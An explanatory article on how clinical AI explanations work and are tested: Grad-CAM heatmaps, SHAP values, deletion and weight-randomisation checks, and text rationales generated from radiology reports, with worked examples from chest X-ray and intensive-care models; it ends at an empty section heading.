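# Pairing written rationales with feature-importance maps to explain clinical AI predictions

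## What a written rationale and an importance map each say about a prediction

Clinical AI systems make predictions about individual patients, for instance that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or that someone in intensive care is likely to die. Most of these predictions come without reasons. A neural network computes a score from the image or record using millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read a reason off those parameters. Developers therefore add explanations, commonly a written rationale or an importance map. A written rationale is text, generated by the predicting model or a second model, that gives reasons for the prediction. An importance map, or feature attribution, scores each part of the input (an image region, a laboratory value, a word) by how much it contributed to the prediction. For images, software usually overlays the scores as colours to make a heatmap or saliency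 map.

Researchers have tested importance maps with clinicians far more often than written rationales, at least in imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 used methods that score parts of the input, and none of the 33 methods the review counted is a free-text rationale.

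Clinicians want explanations so they can check a prediction against what they know of the patient before acting on it. Patients also have some legal grounds to ask for them under the EU's AI Act and its data-protection law, the GDPR, though Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice.

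The EU AI Act's right to "clear and meaningful explanations" covers only decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). That list includes emergency triage systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*), but an X-ray classifier that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device would normally fall outside it. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026) also delayed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*).

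The GDPR right to an explanation applies to decisions that a machine makes alone, but in a hospital a clinician usually makes the decision. In a 2025 credit-scoring case (judgment published on BAILII), the EU's Court of Justice held that neither a formula nor a list of every processing step is enough, but that telling the person how different data would have changed the result might be. No court seems to have applied that ruling to a clinical case yet.

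### An X-ray and an intensive-care record

The first example is a chest X-ray model like the one Kayser, Menzat and colleagues built for *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study with doctors and medical students. An image network condenses the X-ray into a 7-by-7 grid, with 1,024 numbers in each cell. One branch pools the grid and predicts a finding. A second branch generates a sentence from the same grid and the predicted finding. Grad-CAM produces the heatmap by combining the image network's last feature layer with the gradients of the prediction.

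Suppose the model predicts pneumonia. The written rationale might be:

> Patchy opacity in the right lower lobe, likely pneumonia.

The heatmap would be the same X-ray with a red and yellow patch over the lower part of the right lung. (That lung appears on the left of the picture, because radiologists view the film as if they were facing the patient.)

The second example is an invented model that predicts death in intensive care from age, vital signs and laboratory values. Its average prediction across patients is 12%, and for one patient it predicts 34%. The importance map here is a column of SHAP values rather than a coloured image. Each SHAP value is one feature's share of the gap between this patient's prediction and the average. The method computes that share by averaging the feature's effect over combinations of the other features.

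| Input | This patient | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 4.6 mmol/L | +0.10 |
| Age | 78 years | +0.07 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 58 mmHg | +0.06 |
| Creatinine | 1.9 mg/dL | +0.02 |
| Heart rate | 84 per minute | −0.03 |

The shares add up to 0.22, which is exactly the distance from 0.12 to 0.34. They always do, since the method splits a prediction f(x) as follows, where E[f(X)] is the average prediction and each Φ is one feature's SHAP value:

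f(x) = E[f(X)] + Φ₁(x) + Φ₂(x) + … + Φ_d(x)

A written rationale for the same patient might be:

> High risk of death. Raised lactate together with low blood pressure suggests septic shock, which an older patient is less likely to survive.

### What the map leaves out

If the heatmap is accurate, the radiologist can see from the red patch that the prediction depended on the lower right lung, but not what the network detected there. It could have been pneumonia, collapsed lung, fluid, or an electrode lead lying across the chest. The map is also coarse. Its underlying grid has 49 cells, each covering about 2% of the image, and the patch's smooth edges come from stretching those few values over the whole film. Ankolekar makes a similar criticism of variable rankings, which show that a variable mattered but not how it interacted with the others or why a particular threshold was significant.

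Numbers look more exact than colours, which probably makes them easier to over-read. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor using a model that predicts chronic heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. This doesn't guarantee that similar patients of a similar age get a similar value. Even if a plot of many patients shows the values rising with age, that doesn't guarantee that this patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older. A doctor could naturally draw both conclusions. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age rise across the patient's nearest neighbours, but his own prediction falls when only his age increases.

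This apparent contradiction follows from the formula above, because each feature's SHAP value can depend on all the features. Raising the age may also change the share that goes to, say, chest pain during exercise, which a plot of the SHAP values for age does not show. The doctor's reading is safe only if the model is additive, meaning a sum of separate functions of one feature each, or close to additive for patients like this one. So in the intensive-care example, +0.10 for lactate is a share of the credit for one prediction. It is not a forecast of how far the prediction would drop if the lactate came down, and it is certainly not an estimate of what lowering lactate would do for the patient.

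Günther and colleagues propose putting a card next to the SHAP values, with plain instructions on which conclusions the reader may draw. Unlike a written rationale, which gives a medical reason for the prediction, the card describes how the SHAP values behave.

### What the text adds, and where it comes from

Unlike the heatmap, the sentence names what is in the region ("opacity") and connects it to a disease ("likely pneumonia"). Kayser and colleagues trained their model on sentences from real radiology reports, which link a finding to its evidence and include location, size, severity, certainty and alternative diagnoses. A heatmap can show location and perhaps rough size, but it cannot express "no fluid around the lung" or "collapse is also possible".

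The weakness is in how the model learns to write the sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that training a text generator on explanations written by people makes its text convincing but doesn't guarantee that the text describes the model. The X-ray model fits that description fairly well. Its writing branch receives the predicted finding and has learned what radiologists tend to write about such findings. Even its use of the word "likely" comes from radiologists' habits and may not match the probability that the other branch computed.

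The intensive-care rationale shows the same problem more clearly. The invented mortality model has neither an input nor an output for septic shock. A language model could easily supply the phrase from general medical knowledge, and it may well describe the patient correctly without describing any part of the mortality model's calculation. The reader also cannot check the claim "together with" against the table, which lists separate SHAP values for lactate and blood pressure.

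People want both a written rationale and an importance map because the map ties the explanation to particular parts of the input, and the text gives those parts a medical meaning. They also hope that each could expose errors in the other. If the text describes the right lower lobe but the heatmap highlights the left shoulder, something has gone wrong, and a clinician can notice this without knowing anything about neural networks. It is harder to say how much a match should reassure her, because that depends on what a match is evidence of.

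### A bounding box is not an importance map

Some systems draw a bounding box around the opacity to mark where the finding lies. A box differs from a heatmap, though people treat the two as interchangeable. A radiologist can draw a box without using a model, and a detection model can output one without explaining why it predicted pneumonia.

The distinction matters most when researchers grade heatmaps against boxes that radiologists drew around the disease. If the red patch falls inside the box, the map points to the diseased area, which is medically useful but weak evidence about what drove the prediction. If a model reached the right answer from something irrelevant in the corner of the film, an accurate map of its behaviour should miss the box. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that researchers should not measure how well an explanation reflects a model by comparing it with human labels,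 because a method must also be able to explain the model's mistakes.

### Four properties that come apart

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. Both definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg, who think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in high-stakes decisions, because the reader believes it. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful it is for particular models and inputs.

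Explanation correctness is how far the medical statements or locations in an explanation are true of the patient. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate it on a seven-point scale for both heatmaps and text. An explanation's correctness is separate from the prediction's. In one case, the model correctly identified aspiration (material breathed into the lungs), but the radiologists rated its explanations poorly. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, but they rated its explanations highly. Finally, agreement is how far the rationale and the importance map point to the same parts of the input.

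An invented case shows how any of these can occur alone. A patient has pneumonia in the left lower lobe, behind the heart, where a hurried reader easily misses it. The model correctly predicts pneumonia, but it has learned to rely on the word PORTABLE in the corner of the film, which appears mostly on films of patients too ill to leave their beds.

| Explanation | Faithful | Plausible | Medically correct | Agrees with the other form |
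|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap over the word PORTABLE, next to a text about the right lower lobe | Yes | No | No | No |
| Text: "Opacity in the right lower lobe suggests pneumonia", next to that heatmap | No | Yes | No | No |
| Text: "Opacity behind the heart suggests pneumonia", next to the same heatmap | No | No, the hurried reader sees nothing there | Yes | No |
| Text: "A narrowed right shoulder joint suggests pneumonia", next to a faulty heatmap over that shoulder | No | No | No | Yes |

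Only the explanation in the first row would show the hospital what is wrong with its model, yet a clinician would reasonably take it for a broken heatmap. The third row shows that plausibility depends on the reader, since a chest radiologist who knows to look behind the heart might find that text entirely convincing.

### Four questions to ask of a pair

Whether the written rationale and the importance map agree is the easiest of the four questions to answer, because it only requires comparing the two, without inspecting the model or examining the patient. That may be why it is tempting to let this question stand in for the other three.

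Finding out whether a written rationale or an importance map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model did, takes experiments on the model, such as deleting the part of the input that the explanation identifies as important and checking whether the prediction changes. Asking doctors will not settle the question. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

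Is each form medically correct? Here doctors are exactly the right people to ask, along with later scans and test results.

Only a comparison of clinicians' decisions with and without a written rationale or importance map can show whether it helps them. An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg, for example, imagine a system that explains its verdicts on a text by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the verdict is correct and random punctuation marks when the verdict is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflects how the model reached its verdict.

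## Computing an importance map and checking it against the model

Researchers usually compute importance maps with Grad-CAM for medical images and with SHAP for patient records. Both methods produce a map for almost any input, but neither indicates when the map explains the prediction poorly, so researchers test the maps against the model.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

The earlier X-ray model's grid, with 1,024 numbers in each cell, can be seen as 1,024 small 7-by-7 pictures, called channels. A channel has high values where the network has detected a particular pattern, perhaps a hazy texture or a sharp edge. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues showed in *Grad-CAM* (2016) how to turn such channels into a heatmap.

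Each channel first needs a weight. Software takes the model's score for pneumonia, y, and works out its gradient for every value in the channel, meaning how fast the score would rise if that value rose slightly. The weight of channel k is the average of those gradients over all Z cells (here 49):

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The software then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels up cell by cell, and sets any negative total to zero:

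L = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Here is the second step for an invented network with four cells and two channels, whose weights are 0.2 and −0.1.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Selvaraju and colleagues keep only the positive part to show the regions that raise the score. Without that step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question. But the step also prevents a radiologist from seeing evidence against a diagnosis. The top left cell counted against pneumonia and the top right cell was neutral, but they look identical in the heatmap.

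Averaging the gradients also discards any variation in a channel's importance across the image. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes multiplying each value by its own gradient before adding. Both methods give the same map for many X-ray networks, because these networks average each channel over the grid and take a weighted sum of the averages, which makes the gradient the same in every cell of a channel. Before negative values are set to zero, the cells of that map add up to the pneumonia score apart from a constant.

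This explains the score exactly in terms of the grid cells, but not in terms of the film's pixels. By the last layer of a deep network, each cell's values depend on pixels well outside its own square, so a red cell over the right lower lobe doesn't guarantee that the decisive pixels were there.

### How small a finding the grid can show

Each cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers about 2% of the image, and no choice of weights can locate anything within a cell. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) calculate how many cells a finding covers by multiplying its share of the image by the number of cells. They argue from geometry that a finding needs to cover about four cells, or 8% of the film on a 7-by-7 grid, before the hottest point of the map can land on it reliably. A lung nodule 2 cm across on a standard 35-by-43 cm film covers about a tenth of one cell.

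They tested this on 859 brain MRI slices with tumours, using a classifier with 97.9% accuracy and an 8-by-8 grid. Pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.90 cells, and Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the tumour in only 1.3% of those slices. For meningiomas, which covered about three cells, the figure was 46.9%.

Earlier layers of a network have finer grids, although they detect simpler patterns. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues added a 30-by-30 layer to their variant of the method, its hit rate on pituitary tumours rose from 7.3% to 27.7%. It still missed nearly three in four, even though the classifier almost never got the diagnosis wrong.

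### Occlusion and integrated gradients

Occlusion is the most direct method. Software covers one patch of the image, reruns the model, records how far the prediction falls, and moves on to the next patch. Occlusion needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes many runs, and the result depends on the size of the patch and what fills it.

Integrated gradients instead starts from a neutral image x′, often plain black, and changes it gradually into the real image x, adding up each pixel's gradient on the way:

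IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). The method scores each pixel separately, which avoids the problem of the coarse grid, but the first factor causes a different one. If the neutral image is black, a black pixel scores zero even if the model relied on it. This matters when an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, because the air that has leaked around the lung looks nearly black and that darkness is the finding.

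Speed probably explains much of Grad-CAM's popularity. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, timed 16 heatmap methods on brain tumour MRI. Grad-CAM took 0.6 seconds per heatmap, integrated gradients about a minute, and occlusion more than 16 minutes.

### Dividing a risk between lactate and age

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The mathematics is older. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a group fairly among its members, and SHAP treats the features of a patient as the group and the prediction as the winnings. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the share of feature i, out of d features in the set N, as:

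φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The second bracket is how much the prediction changes when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are added in random order. The SHAP value of feature i is therefore the average change in the prediction when i is added, taken over all possible orders.

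Suppose a mortality model has only two features, lactate and age. The baseline risk is 10%. It is 25% with the patient's lactate alone, 15% with age alone, and 40% with both.

| Order of arrival | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 25 − 10 = 15 points | 40 − 25 = 15 points |
| Age, then lactate | 40 − 15 = 25 points | 15 − 10 = 5 points |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 20 points | 10 points |

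The two values add up to 30 points, the full increase from 10% to 40%. On their own, the features add only 15 and 5 points. The other 10 appear only when the patient is old and also has high lactate, and the method gives half of them to each feature. Someone writing an explanation from just "+20" and "+10" can't tell this patient from one whose risks simply add.

Some of that interaction comes from the choice of scale. SHAP software can also work in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the scale on which many risk models sum their terms. On that scale, lactate gets 1.21 and age 0.58, still about two to one, but the interaction shrinks from a third of the total to about an eighth. Whether a rationale should say that age and lactate "together" raised the risk therefore depends partly on a software setting.

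Computing exact values takes four predictions for two features and more than a billion for thirty, so software usually estimates them from a sample of the feature combinations. For models made of decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly.

### What the patient is compared with

The credit each feature gets depends heavily on the 10% baseline. If the hospital instead compares the patient with someone who has the same lactate and an average age, the starting point is 25%, and the remaining 15 points all go to age. If it compares her with someone of her own age and average lactate, lactate gets 25 points and age gets none. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a two-feature formula, and stress that each result is a valid answer to a different question.

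The comparison is usually with the average of some dataset. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, warn that this "average" patient may not resemble a typical case. In one example, they explain a patient's predicted risk of heart disease using data on 1,189 people. The SHAP values add up to −0.19, which they describe as about 36% below the average patient's risk. Those two figures imply an average prediction of about 53% and a prediction of about 34% for this patient. The patient looks healthy compared with a dataset in which more than half of people have heart disease. If the average were 5%, the SHAP values for the same prediction would add up to +0.29.

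### When laboratory values move together

The formula also needs a prediction for a patient whose lactate is treated as unknown. Most models can't make a prediction with a missing value, so the software has to fill one in. The interventional method uses values from other patients, regardless of the known features. The conditional method uses values only from patients who match on the known features. The two methods agree if the features are independent, but features in a blood panel seldom are.

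An example adapted from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows the difference between the interventional and conditional methods. Suppose a model predicts 1 when creatinine is high and 0 when it is not, and does not use urea. Half of all patients have high creatinine, and urea matches creatinine in 90% of all patients. For a patient with both high, the interventional method gives creatinine 0.5 and urea 0. The conditional method gives creatinine 0.3 and urea 0.2, crediting urea even though the model does not use it, because high urea makes high creatinine likely.

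*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the two methods suit different uses. Interventional values worked better for applicants who wanted to change a model's prediction, while conditional values could recover more of the truly relevant genes in a biological dataset. A clinician who wants to know what produced a prediction has a question like the applicants', so the interventional method seems the better choice.

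However, *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that when features are correlated, this method runs the model on inputs far from its training data. For example, it might combine one patient's haemoglobin with another's haematocrit, giving a pair of values that no living person has. The model still returns a number for this input, and that number goes into the average. TreeSHAP offers both methods, so a paper that reports "SHAP values" without saying which method it used omits a detail that can change the ranking.

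Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, tried to test SHAP and other methods against known answers. They built 24 datasets from two features and a simple rule, trained tree models on them, and compared the maps with the importance the rule implies. The SHAP methods consistently assigned more importance to one feature than the other, even where the rule depended equally on both.

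This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it sounds. In one of those balanced datasets, the random forest's built-in importance scores were 0.69 and 0.31, so an uneven map may have described the forest accurately. Where the rule used only one feature, the reference answer still credited the other feature in proportion to its correlation, so a map that accurately described the model would have scored lower.

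### A separate map for every word

A classifier has one score per diagnosis to explain. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and writes text, produces a probability for each next word. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Grad-CAM can explain any such output, including a single word of a caption. A twelve-word sentence therefore has twelve maps, and a single heatmap for the report is either an average of the word maps or the map for one word that someone chose.

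Some words in a rationale depend on the image more than others. After writing "opacity in the right lower", a model is nearly certain to write "lobe" even if the film is blank, so a map for "lobe" has almost nothing to explain. The same can happen with the word a clinician cares about. After "consolidation consistent with", a model may write "pneumonia" mostly because of the preceding words. The image influenced the earlier word "consolidation", and a map for "pneumonia" alone will miss that.

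The prompt also gets a share of the credit. Suppose it mentions fever and cough. The chance that the model writes "pneumonia" is 5% with a blank film and a neutral prompt, 35% with the film alone, 45% with the prompt alone, and 55% with both. By the same arithmetic as before, the film gets 20 points and the prompt 30. Most heatmap software then rescales the map so that its hottest cell is bright red, so the film would look just as red if its share were 2 points. Unless the image's share is shown next to the map, a reader can't tell whether the model used the film much.

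*Saliency-R1* (2026) tests several maps of this kind on a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It removes the pixels that each map ranks highest and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. The paper's own method matched or beat the alternatives, with a lead of 2.6% to 5.5% on one dataset of captioned photographs. The images were not medical, and the score averages over the whole answer, so in a clinical answer a word like "lobe" would count as much as "pneumonia".

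### Deleting what the map ranks highest

Removing the top-ranked parts is the commonest test of faithfulness. If the map is right about what mattered, the prediction should fall quickly. The insertion test runs the other way: it starts from an empty image and puts the top-ranked parts back first, and the prediction should recover quickly. *LAYER* (2025), which ranks tissue layers in images from people with low back pain, gives a standard way to score the deletion test. If dₖ is the model's output after k removals, out of K in all, the score is the area under the curve:

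deletion score = (1/K) Σₖ ½(dₖ₋₁ + dₖ)

Suppose a model predicts a pneumonia risk of 0.90 from an X-ray with three regions. Removing the regions in the map's order lowers the predicted risk to 0.40, 0.20 and then 0.10, for a score of 0.37. Removing them in the opposite order lowers it to 0.85, 0.70 and then 0.10, for a score of 0.68. Lower scores are better, so the map's order is clearly better than the reverse.

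Removing part of an image is difficult because the software has to put something in its place. If it uses black squares, the prediction may fall because the evidence is gone or because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They then deleted patches in the order given by various heatmap methods, or in random order, and varied what replaced them. With attention masking, the software drops the patch from the network's calculations instead of replacing it.

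| Order of deletion | Score with black patches | Score with attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM hardly beats random order and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random, but both easily beat it with attention masking. A team that tried only black patches could have concluded that its heatmaps were worthless. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor results with black patches to the unusual inputs they create. Their classifier was right in only 57% of cases, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to better models, though the dependence on how patches are hidden probably does.

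One remedy is to delete the top-ranked parts from all the training images and retrain the model, so that images with gaps resemble its training data. But this tests the retrained model rather than the one the clinician uses.

A deletion test can also give a good map a low score. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs and either side would be enough for the prediction, removing the left side doesn't change the prediction, even though the map was right to highlight it. The test can also inflate the score of a map that shares its assumptions, such as an occlusion map made with grey patches when the test also uses grey patches.

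### Scrambling the weights

A different kind of test changes the model but keeps the image the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmap each time. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its heatmap looks like the original, the original wasn't showing what the trained network had learned.

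They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong answers, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. A heatmap that depends on the link between image and diagnosis should also change when the labels are shuffled.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisp and attractive outlines, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared these two failing methods to an edge detector, a filter that outlines the shapes in any picture without a model.

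When the researchers compared only the size of each integrated gradients score, which is all that many heatmaps show, the maps still resembled the originals after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the bird in one photograph stayed recognisable. But when they included plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original maps dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

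In 2026, a brain MRI study by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues repeated the weight test on a medical model. Among the existing methods, LayerCAM most often placed its highest-scoring point inside the tumour, in 30.7% of slices compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM. A hospital choosing a method by eye would likely have picked LayerCAM, even though its map depended little on the classifier's weights.

The test can rule out a method, but passing it doesn't show that any particular map is right. A map of random dots would also pass if the dots depended on the model's weights, because the dots would change completely when the weights changed.

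Jin and colleagues used a more demanding test, in which they knew in advance what a faithful heatmap should show. They generated artificial brain tumours on several types of MRI scan and trained a model to grade them. The tumour's shape always matched the grade on one type, T1C, but only 70% of the time on another, FLAIR. When the researchers made the two shapes indicate different grades, the model followed T1C in 99% of cases. A faithful heatmap should therefore concentrate on the tumour in the T1C scan. None of the 16 heatmap methods averaged above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Grad-CAM scored 0.02.

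Guided Backpropagation scored highest, at 0.49, even though it had failed the weight test. This is probably because the score measured how much of the T1C heat fell inside the tumour, and the method tends to highlight edges, including those of tumours. LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of the image, did best of the 16 methods on a deletion test but scored 0.05 here. A claim that a heatmap method "passed a faithfulness test" therefore means little unless it specifies the test.

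### Infidelity and stability

The deletion test uses only the order of the scores, while infidelity also uses their sizes. Infidelity compares the change in prediction that the map implies with the actual change, over many deletions D.

infidelity = average over D of ( Σ_{i in D} φᵢ − [ f(x) − f(x without D) ] )²

In the lactate example, the SHAP values imply that removing lactate should lower the risk by 20 points, but the risk actually falls from 40% to 15%, a drop of 25 points. Removing age should lower it by 10 points but lowers it by 15. Removing both lowers it by 30 points, as the values imply. The squared errors are 25, 25 and 0, which average about 17.

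Those SHAP values were computed correctly. The error arises because the model has an interaction between features, which a list of separate scores can't represent. High infidelity can therefore mean that the map is bad or that the model is too complicated for any map of this kind. Like deletion, infidelity also depends on what replaces the missing parts.

Stability asks whether the map stays similar when the input changes slightly. A common measure takes the largest change in the map over all small changes δ to the input:

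max-sensitivity = max over small δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

Clinicians have good reason to want explanations that stay stable when a patient's data barely change. If a repeat blood test moves the lactate from 4.6 to 4.5 and the main reason for the prediction switches from lactate to age, they are unlikely to trust the explanation. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, who are often the patients whose predictions doctors most want explained.

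But stability is not evidence of faithfulness. A map that always highlights the centre of the film is perfectly stable, even if the model relies on other regions. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), infidelity rose sharply once two or three layers of a network had random weights, while max-sensitivity hardly changed. The maps became less faithful without becoming less stable. A faithful map can also be unstable, because it has to change abruptly when the model abruptly changes which features it relies on.

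### What a radiologist's outline can test

Many medical papers skip these tests and instead compare the heatmap with an outline a radiologist drew around the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known comparison of this kind. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others did the same independently to show how well radiologists agree. The researchers then tested seven heatmap methods against the first pair's outlines.

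Grad-CAM generally did best, but it matched the outlines less closely than the second group of radiologists did. Its overlap with the outlines was 26.6% lower than theirs on average (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hottest point landed inside the outline 29.4% less often (15.0% to 43.2%). The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Small, multiple or irregularly shaped findings were generally the hardest. For consolidation, however, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'.

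These figures, like a comparison with bounding boxes, measure medical correctness rather than faithfulness, because the radiologists drew the outlines without reference to the model. Saporta and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model or the heatmap method caused the errors.

Their results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show why. The model detected these devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), but the heatmap's hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM's grid may be too coarse for a thin tube, which would be a harmless flaw in the heatmap. Or the model may have learned what films of very ill patients look like, which would be a serious flaw in the model that the heatmap showed accurately. The overlap score would be the same in either case.

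In the brain MRI study, gliomas and meningiomas covered about the same number of grid cells, but the best method hit 75.1% of the meningiomas and only 23.6% of the gliomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly from swelling around the tumour, which lies outside the outline. If so, some heatmaps were counted as misses even though they correctly showed what the classifier used. In the breast MRI study, conversely, most maps for malignant cases highlighted the lesion, but their deletion scores differed widely.

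A team can investigate such a case by covering the outlined tumour and checking whether the prediction holds. If it does, the model had other evidence for it. If it doesn't, the tumour probably mattered, unless the model was reacting to the patch that covered it.

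## Generating the written rationale

Grad-CAM and SHAP don't produce text, so another part of the system has to write the rationale, usually without using an importance map. A developer can attach a text decoder to the classifier, have a vision-language model reason in writing before it answers, or pass the patient's data and the predicted risk to a separate language model. The writing model's inputs mostly determine what the text can reveal about the prediction.

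### Sentences taken from radiology reports

A text decoder needs thousands of X-rays paired with sentences that explain a diagnosis, and paying radiologists to write those sentences is expensive. In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) instead extracted them from 227,827 existing reports to create the MIMIC-NLE (natural language explanation) dataset.

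The descriptive parts of the reports contained about 1.38 million sentences. The team dropped sentences about patient history, recommendations or scanning technique, because the X-ray alone can't support them. The labelling program CheXbert then listed the findings in each remaining sentence, and twelve rules picked out the sentences in which one finding is evidence for another. For example, the rules keep a sentence that mentions consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pneumonia, because consolidation is evidence for pneumonia. They exclude one that mentions consolidation and collapsed lung tissue, because both could be interpretations of the same shadow. When the link between findings is weaker, the rules also require a phrase like "compatible with" or "worrisome for".

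This left 38,003 pairs of images and sentences, less than 3% of the original sentences. One of the researchers checked 100 of them and found that 92 correctly linked the evidence to the diagnosis.

### How the decoder writes

The classifier rates each of ten findings as negative, uncertain or positive, and the decoder writes a sentence for every diagnosis rated uncertain or positive. In the best-rated version, the decoder receives the 49 cells of the image grid, a 50th entry that encodes all the predictions, and the name of the diagnosis to explain. It writes one word at a time. Training raises the probability of each word w that the radiologist actually wrote, given the words before it:

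loss = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, grid, predictions, diagnosis)

Training also adjusts the image network to reduce this loss. Kayser and colleagues hoped this would make the classifier learn features that fit the reasons for a diagnosis. The classifier's AUROC was 0.652 on its own. It rose to 0.664 with one decoder and fell to 0.646 and 0.625 with two others.

The decoder receives the same image features as the classifier but not the weights the classifier applies to them, so it has no direct information about which cells raised the pneumonia score. The loss also doesn't measure whether the decoder identifies those cells, since the target is always what a radiologist wrote about the film.

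A clinician rated the sentences for 50 X-rays from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The highest-rated decoder averaged 2.90, and the radiologists' sentences averaged only 3.20, partly because the clinician disagreed with the original reports. The researchers also computed an automatic score based on whether a generated sentence cites the same type of evidence as the radiologist's. The decoder with the highest automatic score, 78%, got the clinician's lowest rating, 2.60. About 77% of the sentences in MIMIC-NLE cite a lung opacity, so a decoder can get a high automatic score by mentioning one every time.

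### Why the text can justify any label

Researchers call this design predict-then-explain. During training, the decoder receives the true diagnosis and a sentence that supports it, but in use it receives the classifier's prediction. MIMIC-NLE has no sentences for diagnoses that the radiologist ruled out, so the decoder is never trained on what to write when the evidence is missing. If the classifier wrongly predicts pneumonia, the most probable output is an ordinary pneumonia sentence. This is probably how the model in the earlier example produced a highly rated explanation for bleeding into the air sacs when there was no bleeding.

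A language model can write fluent text without seeing the image. In *Multimodal Modelling of Chest X-Rays*, Blasko (2024) trained a "blind" model that received only a prompt such as "Evidence for pneumonia". Its sentences scored 0.16 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the radiologists' wording, against 0.30 for Blasko's full model. Blasko still found the blind model's sentences convincing, though no clinician rated them.

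Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, share Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to training on human explanations. Their alternative uses as few as five radiologist-written sentences per diagnosis, mainly to teach the style. Another network turns each generated sentence into an image, which the classifier then processes. Training favours sentences whose images produce classifier features similar to those of the original X-ray and lead to the same prediction.

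This ties the text more closely to the classifier than copying radiologists does. However, the network rebuilds the image from a numerical encoding of the sentence, not from its words. The encoding could therefore contain information that helps satisfy the training objective but doesn't appear in the text.

### Reasoning before the answer

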